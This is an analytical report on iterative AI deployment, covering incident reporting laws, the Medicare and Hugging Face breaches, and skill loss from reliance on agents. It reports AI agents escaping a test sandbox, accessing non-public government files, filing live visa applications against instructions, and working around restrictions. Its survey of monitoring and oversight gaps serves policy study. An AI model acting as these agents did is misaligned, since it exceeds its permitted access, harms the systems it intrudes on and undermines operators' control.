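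These results cover small steps and known faults. At the average pace since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a two-point gap is about two months of progress. Sonnet 5 could also test each attempt on the stronger model, which a developer can't do with a model that doesn't exist yet. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models into better agents. They also warn that some faults have no test because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, and that others may appear only over days of work. Half-hour experiments are of little use against faults that slow to appear. Alignment might then keep improving but fall behind ability.

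In the study, the agents' improvements to a model generalised only when they reduced the same fault in several different settings, rather than on a single test. If that is also true of deployment, a developer would learn more from an assistant used in fifty varied firms than from one used in fifty similar firms, even if the number of payments were the same.

### How different the next system is

All this evidence comes from models of fairly similar capability, and some people think it has almost no bearing on far more capable AI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, argues that the systems worth fearing would plan privately, understand the world as people do and act on goals of their own. According to the post, the language models of the time did not do this, and the same limit that made them safe also kept them from doing original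 science. It concludes that researchers who remove this limit to make models more useful will remove the safety as well.

The post describes a hypothetical researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe and then changes the models' design to fix a weakness. The change invalidates an assumption behind that conclusion, but the researcher doesn't notice and still thinks of the system as a language model with a small adjustment. On this view, years of experience with weak agents could do harm by making people confident about a system to which none of that experience applies.

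A commenter replied that AI no smarter than people could transform research, so lessons about such systems would be valuable even if they didn't apply to smarter ones. He also thought a powerful agent might be able to do complicated planning only in writing, where people could read it. He put the chance of this at about 15% for AI that can automate research. Another commenter thought it much more likely, but mentioned that developers might later replace written reasoning with less transparent recurrence. Astra's reported design is a partial step in that direction. The post's author conceded that the title might have been too strong but stood by the main point, that we can learn little about the limits of later models from the limits of today's.

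The events of 2026 count against the strong version of this claim. Language models now pursue tasks for many hours, and they work around restrictions and explain away evidence that they should stop. Researchers can study these two faults directly, and some of their remedies work on larger models. The author could answer that reinforcement learning was the kind of change the post predicted. If so, earlier experience still had some use after the change, since Anthropic recognised both faults in its incidents from milder cases, but it became a poor guide to how severe the faults could become.

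Supporters of iterative deployment argue that lessons from today's agents need to hold only for the next system, not for a superintelligence, because people will then learn from that system about the one after it. This argument follows from OpenAI's belief in continuous progress, but it also requires developers to notice when an old safeguard has failed.

Let q be the probability that existing safeguards work on the next system. If they don't, let d be the probability that staged use reveals the problem before it does serious harm. The risk of serious harm at each step is then

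(1 − q)(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.8 and d is 0.9. The risk is then 2% per step, or about 18% over ten steps. If agents become harder to monitor and d falls to 0.5, the risk rises to 10% per step, or about 65% over ten steps. Safeguards that often fail are tolerable if people reliably catch the failures in time, so concealed problems are more worrying than persistent ones.

Taking smaller steps may not reduce the total risk. If developers halve the size of each step, they may halve the chance that safeguards fail at each one, but they then need twice as many steps to reach the same ability, so the total risk stays at about 18%. Smaller steps help when they also make failures milder or easier to notice. They probably do, since a model that is slightly more persistent than the last is likely to try something minor before something serious. But the step has to be small in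 every respect that affects safety. A model can score only a little higher on a general index of ability and still work ten times as long without stopping, reveal less of its reasoning or come from a different training programme.

People also need to learn from one system before the next arrives. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after releasing several stronger models. It had the records all along but hadn't searched them in the right way. A small firm using an office assistant would probably take longer to find a comparable failure, if it found one at all.

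Developers can judge the size of a step by predicting a new model's faults before testing it. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model receives records of how other models changed when researchers trained them on a particular set of data. It then estimates the probability that the same data will make a new model choose misaligned answers more often, across 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Developers could make similar forecasts about agents during limited deployment. If the forecasts were accurate for several generations and then became inaccurate, developers would have a reason to hold the next model back until they understood why.

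## Whether institutions adapt after exposure and incidents

A developer that finds a fault in its agent can retrain it. But legislators, banks and security teams have to close most of the preparedness gap, and they can respond only to incidents they know about. An incident makes people safer only if someone detects, discloses and investigates it, and the findings lead to a rule or defence that takes effect before the next large gain in ability.

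If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of incidents lead to a timely remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Delays also add up. If a company takes two months to notice an incident and another month to report it, three months pass before anyone outside the company starts work on the problem.

### Aviation's reporting system

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports of near misses the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their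 licences. In 1976 the agency gave the job to NASA, which had no power to punish them.

NASA removes names from aviation safety reports, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, so the incentive evidently works. The number of crashes these reports have prevented is harder to estimate, because airlines also got better radar, simulators and collision warnings over the same decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It discusses near misses and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system.

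Reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners there had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

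Reporting near misses would be harder for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot usually notices a near miss, but a developer may have to search an enormous number of records to learn what its agents did. The developer also has more to lose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which could help someone sue or prosecute it. Governments could promise immunity, but a promise broad enough to reassure a large company might also excuse serious negligence.

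Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a warning about one type stays useful for years, while AI developers replace their models within months. After a crash, the safety board can compel the airline to provide evidence, but there is no equivalent investigator for American AI developers.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

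The intrusion took almost two months to detect, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, didn't notice it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government, emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public on 10 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier that month, but that the government received no formal notice until a week after the meeting.

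The Australian side was slow as well. Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. Australia's home affairs minister later said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, compared with two and a half years previously. If he is right, a criminal could have used the same weakness before anyone at the agency read the warning.

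The government acted faster once the case became public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about OpenAI's delay and promising to find out why government systems had missed the breach. The responsible minister asked officials to move the data from the ageing portal to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government plans a regulator that can fine developers and test their models, and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

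This is the clearest case so far of a small incident leading to plans for a law. The breach did little damage, but HeadTopics reports that it broke no Australian law, which revealed a gap. However, the recommendation on incident reports is only that the government "consider" making them mandatory. The government also kept the review's findings secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so other countries with old statistics portals can't learn much from them.

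The case is weaker evidence for releasing agents, because Australia learned from an internal OpenAI agent that customers could not buy. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The second case also began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, agents being tested on their hacking ability left their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People can learn from such an incident, but it is not evidence about what they learn from public deployment, because the agents were not in public use.

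Detection went much better here. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. A company with a capable security team can evidently detect incidents in a way that Services Australia could not, but most firms that use AI have no such team.

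OpenAI then limited what investigators could examine. Its report appeared in August alongside one by METR and Redwood Research, which described how about 700 agents had joined the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave the two groups access to only 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine the effectiveness of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. They could therefore explain much more about the agents' behaviour than about why the company failed to stop it.

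The disclosure nevertheless helped people find other incidents. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach because of Hugging Face, and other developers found similar cases in their own records. But CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

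California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, but state officials said the attack fell below its threshold. The law mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause a catastrophe, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers some dangerous deception by models, but not deception during an evaluation. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another.

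### Which laws followed incidents

Several laws and agreements on AI came into force or took shape around the time of these incidents.

| Measure | Origin | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Proposal in January 2025, signature in September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | First signature in 2025, final version in March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | On the books by October 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
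| EU powers over general-purpose models | AI Act of 2024 | August 2026 |
| EU delay to high-risk duties | Commission proposal in November 2025 | New deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Signature in September 2026 | First milestones in December 2026 |
| Australian AI safety law | Review after the Medicare breach | Legislation planned for 2027 |

Most of these came too early to be responses to either break-in. California and New York had finished their laws before June 2026, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. This is evidence that states copy one another, which may be useful, but not that Illinois learned from an incident.

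Public exposure helped shape Europe's rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's original draft of 2021 didn't regulate such models separately. Legislators had started to discuss them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they wrote most of the detailed duties in 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had set two years earlier.

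The EU had meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The change took effect on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. But the Commission had proposed it eight months before, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Even a law passed quickly can leave a preparedness gap if nobody has worked out how to comply with it.

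New York has also regulated chatbots. One law requires operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. Another, signed in October 2026 and effective from June 2027, restricts manipulative and flattering behaviour towards minors. These laws are better evidence for the value of exposure than anything that followed the two break-ins, because they address harms that became obvious only through public use. But the second law takes effect more than four years after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 parents had already sued developers over the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots.

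Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of powerful models, one week after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they had taken it from a discussion draft seven weeks older, so the attack can't have prompted the original proposal, though it may have helped the bill along. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress, likewise builds on proposals it published in June. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). As of late November, none of the mandatory federal proposals had become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules.

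### Washington's response from October to December

The federal executive branch responded to incidents more directly. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that President Trump formed an AI task force in late September after a series of breaches by AI models alarmed the public so much that his administration could not ignore it. He signed the White House accord with leading AI companies around the same time.

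In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, although it had been instructed to fill in a practice form. None went through. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that it called this a national security obligation but did not mention any penalty for ignoring it.

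On 15 October the task force asked a senior defence official to design a reporting system. A day later three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, which they had presumably started writing before the request. The guidance fills part of the gap in California's law because it treats an agent's significant evasion of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the developer is affected. It also covers near misses. The agencies advise companies to preserve evidence, find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

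The task force gave itself 120 days, until February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In November the approach shifted from threats to incentives when a White House task force recommended liability relief for companies, though accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Shorouk News says the task force advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, an arrangement similar to the one the FAA offers pilots. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. That policy might encourage a bank to report that an agent had broken into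 its systems, but it would give the agent's developer no new reason to report the incident.

On 3 December, officials and six of the companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of the year each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also promised to announce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a problem that closely matches what had gone wrong that summer. The accord is still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

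Other new bodies are less relevant to these incidents. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the Justice Department's group, announced in November, aims to prevent criminals and foreign states from misusing AI. OpenAI's agents broke in without anyone telling them to, so nobody misused them in that sense.

### When a customer's agent goes wrong

All this activity concerns a few large developers. Institutions also need reports from ordinary users if they are to learn from the release of weak agents. New York's stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its incident rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a small software company built an office assistant on an open model below that threshold, and the assistant nearly paid a fraudster, neither the company nor its customer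 would have to report it under that law.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that agents in public use and models that anyone can download also urgently need independent incident reporting. They note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments. The kind of failure that early release is meant to reveal could therefore happen many times without any institution noticing a pattern.

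Members of the public can report incidents to both California and New York, but other firms may not learn much from these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says a company's report must give the nature and date of the incident and state whether it involved a frontier model. These details don't explain what caused the incident. California may share the reports with lawmakers and other agencies, but according to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public records request. NASA, by contrast, publishes pilots' reports with the names removed, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes.

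GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what evidence developers must keep, and more reliable ways to identify which agent took a given action. These changes would have helped in both break-ins. But the proposals focus on frontier developers, and would help less when a clerk catches a mistake by her AI assistant.

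### How fast agents improve while legislators work

California took just under nine months to get SB 53 from proposal to signature, and the law took effect three months later. If agents' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) double every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, a two-hour horizon when legislators start work on a bill would grow to 16 hours after one year and 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, after two.

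These factors apply to the length of tasks, and the danger may grow faster or slower. METR can't yet measure such long tasks reliably, and progress may not keep this pace. But in the Medicare case, nearly five months passed between the breach and the recommendations, long enough for time horizons to more than double at that rate.

Faster reporting would have removed only some of this delay, because eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe one has. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the breach by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, if the breach counted as a critical safety incident. That is doubtful, given how much New York borrowed from California.

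Legislators can also act before an incident. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee thought it would have advanced the state's AI policy by about two years. Newsom's office replied that the later SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. A dramatic incident can leave people's views on regulation largely unchanged. Most of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 would not comment after the attack, and two said they had no regrets.

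How quickly a law goes out of date depends on what it regulates. SB 53's reporting threshold already looked too high seven months after the law took effect, because agents had done something serious that fell far short of a catastrophe. A duty to keep records of what agents do will probably last longer, because investigators will need them however capable agents become.

### Starting early

Supporters of early release can reply that slow institutions need to start sooner. Suppose a country always takes a year to turn its first serious incident into law. If the incident happens in June 2026, the law passes in June 2027, and legislators can spend the following year correcting it. If the incident happens a year later, the first law doesn't pass until June 2028. In both cases agents improve 8-fold between the incident and the law, so starting early doesn't make the first law less out of date.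 But an early start gives the country a regulator, trained staff and some experience before the strongest agents arrive.

Recent events partly support this reply. In March 2024 Dixon and Frase, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the United States had no concerted policy effort to monitor and compile AI incidents. By the end of 2026 it had state reporting laws, federal guidance and officials working on a national system. *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too soon may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. Even a flawed first law can help if lawmakers use what they learn from it to amend it.

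But most of the incidents behind these responses came from tests and internal use, so governments could have received the same warnings without any public release. Public release provides a different kind of information, such as what happens when thousands of small firms let agents handle invoices. The case for early deployment depends on that information leading to better rules or defences, and so far few institutions are collecting it.

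Any head start for institutions also has to exceed the time they lose if early release speeds up AI development. If early release gives legislators their first useful incident eight months sooner but brings dangerous systems forward by six months, institutions gain two months to prepare. If it brings those systems forward by ten months, institutions have two months less than if developers had waited.

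## Whether reliance on agents can be reversed

After a serious incident, a regulator may order a developer to withdraw an agent, or a firm may decide to stop using it. Either step is practical only if users can still get the work done another way.

A firm merely relies on its office assistant if losing it would be a nuisance. It depends on the assistant if the loss would do serious harm before the firm could restore the work. Let R be the time the firm needs to restore the work, N the notice it receives, and S the time it can survive with the work undone. The firm passes this withdrawal test if

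R ≤ N + S

Suppose a firm's suppliers will wait ten days for their money. A clerk who paid invoices by hand last month could start again in two days, so the firm could go back to paying by hand in time even with no notice. If she left two years ago and the firm needs six weeks to hire and train someone, it would need at least 32 days' warning. Even if the firm can find a clerk in time, it may not be able to afford her salary.

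Reliance on agents can become dependence in four ways. People may lose skills or never acquire them, organisations may rebuild their work around agents, and suppliers may become hard to replace. Users may also gain a political interest in keeping access, and so resist withdrawal even if they could manage without agents.

### Skills that people lose or never gain

The best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The software assists the doctor but is not an agent, so the doctor still does the examination and gets more practice than a clerk whose agent handles the whole job.

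*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. But the study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

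A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was no better than at the start once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

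The trial weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't refute it. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help those doctors find more growths, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool that makes no difference to their work. As for the less experienced doctors, the trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so they might have improved more without it. One small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It compared the later work of six doctors and reported better results from those who had trained with AI.

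Learners who use AI to avoid thinking seem to be most at risk. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment where people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Cheaper help led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, which could explain some of the difference.

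Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even if one has practised and the other has relied on AI instead, so their output doesn't show which kind of learner they are. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and matched them with the entrants to two competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the competitions' qualifying rounds admit programmers who have practised and exclude those who have relied on AI. A firm that wants to know whether a clerk could take over from its AI assistant would likewise have to test the clerk without it.

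Few employers run such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that the records AI companies collect cover millions of people but don't show what those people have learned. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, and nobody is in a good position to know whether it is. Agents may also differ from the assistants in these studies.

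### Work rebuilt around agents

The evidence on how organisations change does concern agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers first used Cursor, a coding tool, and then mostly Claude Code.

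The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers more cautiously estimate, by comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, which roughly doubled the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and 32% had no human review. At least 22% must therefore have come from AI and been merged without review by a second person, although the developers who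 submitted them may have read them.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and are little help in judging whether anyone could maintain the code later.

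If the company switched its agents off, output per developer would fall by about a third on the cautious estimate (1 − 1/1.46 ≈ 0.32). The company managed at that rate in early 2025, and its reviewers would have fewer changes to check. Taking over the existing code would be harder. The company's programs grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and AI increased output far more in newer parts of the code than in old ones, so engineers would have to take over the code that people had had the least time to understand. Withdrawing only the AI reviewers, for example because someone had learned to hide malicious code from them, could be worse in the short run, because the other agents would keep producing changes at the same rate.

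This company had unusually favourable conditions, including no limit on spending on AI tools, so others may have changed less. But public projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%, so part of the gap between them and other contributors comes from how they already worked. Changes with signs of AI use also got less review overall, but that difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it reflects the habits of a few prolific people.

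Reviewers can also be least careful with the contributors they know least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

Three withdrawals in 2026 show how hard suppliers are to replace.

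| Model | Notice | What happened | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Unavailable from 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | About two and a half months | Cutoff planned for 12 November, then dropped | Other models in Cursor, or OpenAI's through a separate account |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | Permanent shutdown due on 11 December | Newer OpenAI models |

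The withdrawal of Fable 5 was the most abrupt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government applied export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that the order came at 5.21 pm, and that by 9.59 pm programs calling Fable 5 got an error message directing them to Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

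Someone who picked models from a menu could have switched to Opus 4.8 within minutes, but a program that ran unattended would have stopped until somebody edited it. This was an easy test of whether reliance can be reversed, because hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The accounts also don't cover how many users switched or how much work they lost.

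Cursor's users had longer to prepare for a cutoff. In August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying its models to the coding tool because it didn't trust the new owner to respect its terms. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that developers could keep using the models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. OpenAI extended access on the day of the cutoff, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The episode shows how much notice one supplier gave, but not how users would have coped, because the models remained available throughout.

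That notice came from a contract that Cursor's customers had never seen. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that European law lets cloud customers leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them, but doesn't protect customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has ruled on whether the law covers access to AI models.

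Routine model retirements affect more firms than either dispute. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that OpenAI will not redirect requests automatically, so programs that nobody has updated will stop working. Versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop on the same day. For most programs, replacing the model's name is enough, but some settings have changed, and the recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input. At the beginning of December, a firm whose assistant still ran on GPT-5 mini had about ten days left of its six months' notice, and could switch in time only if somebody there knew which model the assistant used.

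Many firms already move work between models. 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, relaying Futurism, cites data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 American businesses. Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's AI tools because they kept it for the hardest tasks and gave routine ones to cheaper models, including older Anthropic models and open Chinese ones.

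A firm can change its model faster than it can establish that the new one is safe. The 50 firms in the pilot could together repeat their 3,000-payment test in three weeks, but a single firm making 20 payments a week would need almost three years. Until then, it would be relying on evidence from others that the new model is safe.

### Switching agents and doing without them

In all these cases users could replace one AI system with another. A firm that moves its invoices from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 has shown that it doesn't depend on Fable 5, but it may still depend on agents as much as before. In the withdrawal test, R might be an afternoon if the firm can use another agent and six weeks if it needs a person.

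The longer figure matters when all the suppliers fail together. If each of three suppliers independently has a 1% chance of a long interruption in any month, the chance that all three are interrupted in the same month is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance of something that stops all three at once, such as a government order or a fault that their models share, that chance is a thousand times higher, and adding a fourth supplier would not reduce it.

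When the government suspended Fable 5, users could have lost its replacement too. The government acted after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered this as a reason to limit concern, but a more cautious government might have taken it as a reason to suspend those models as well.

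Replacing agents with people is also harder for society as a whole than for any single firm. A firm that loses its AI assistant can hire a clerk from elsewhere, but if every firm loses its assistant in the same week, they all compete for the same few clerks.

### An interest in keeping access

There is much less evidence for the political process. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after a week and charge by use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that the company extended access by a few days after complaints online. This shows that users object to losing a product they like and that a developer listens, but complaining about a price is very different from campaigning against a safety measure.

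Suppliers also have an interest in continued access. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind about Cursor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. If so, OpenAI found it too expensive to turn away a customer it had publicly called untrustworthy, although it also says it obtained stronger protections.

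The government withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, without apparent difficulty. It would have faced more opposition if the model had been running payrolls for two years, and more still if the model had been processing tax returns, because the government would then have been cutting off its own staff. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, would make withdrawal even harder by weakening the people who might want it.

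### Experience and late adoption

Supporters of early release can argue that experience also teaches people to supervise agents. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted it more often. People who have watched an agent fail may know better which jobs to keep doing themselves, and a firm can discover that it needs a manual procedure while its agent still does little.

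Results from one company, reported by He and colleagues, suggest that as developers gain experience with agents, they get better at working with them but would also lose more without them. Developers' output rose to 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and to about twice the earlier level after nine. The typical reviewer, however, still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled, so practice with agents did not lead people there to examine each change more closely.

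Supporters can also argue that waiting would only postpone dependence. For example, two firms might stop replacing people who know the manual work once they adopt agents. The first adopts weak agents now and loses 20% of its remaining experts in that work each year. The second waits four years, adopts much stronger agents and then loses half each year. After five years the first firm has about 33% of these people left and the second has 50%, but after six years both have about a quarter. By then the first firm has had six years to learn how agents fail, compared with two for the second.

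The comparison depends on how fast the late adopter cuts its staff. If it also lost only 20% of them a year, it would still have 64% after six years, and waiting would have preserved a good deal of skill. Stronger agents make faster cuts likely, because they can replace more people at once. But a late adopter that has seen other firms get into trouble might move more cautiously, and it could learn from their mistakes. The early adopter's advantage is also smaller if the agents it learned on fail in different ways from the ones it ends up using.

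### Keeping a way back

For early deployment to remain reversible, firms would have to keep people who can do the work and let them practise. If each of the firm's 20 weekly payments takes 15 minutes by hand, switching the assistant off for one week every three months would mean five hours of work for a clerk each time, or 20 hours a year. The firm would learn how long the work takes without the assistant, whether the written instructions still match the bank's website, and whether anyone else knows the passwords. The clerk would also get the kind of unaided practice that people in the puzzle experiment lost when they asked for help.

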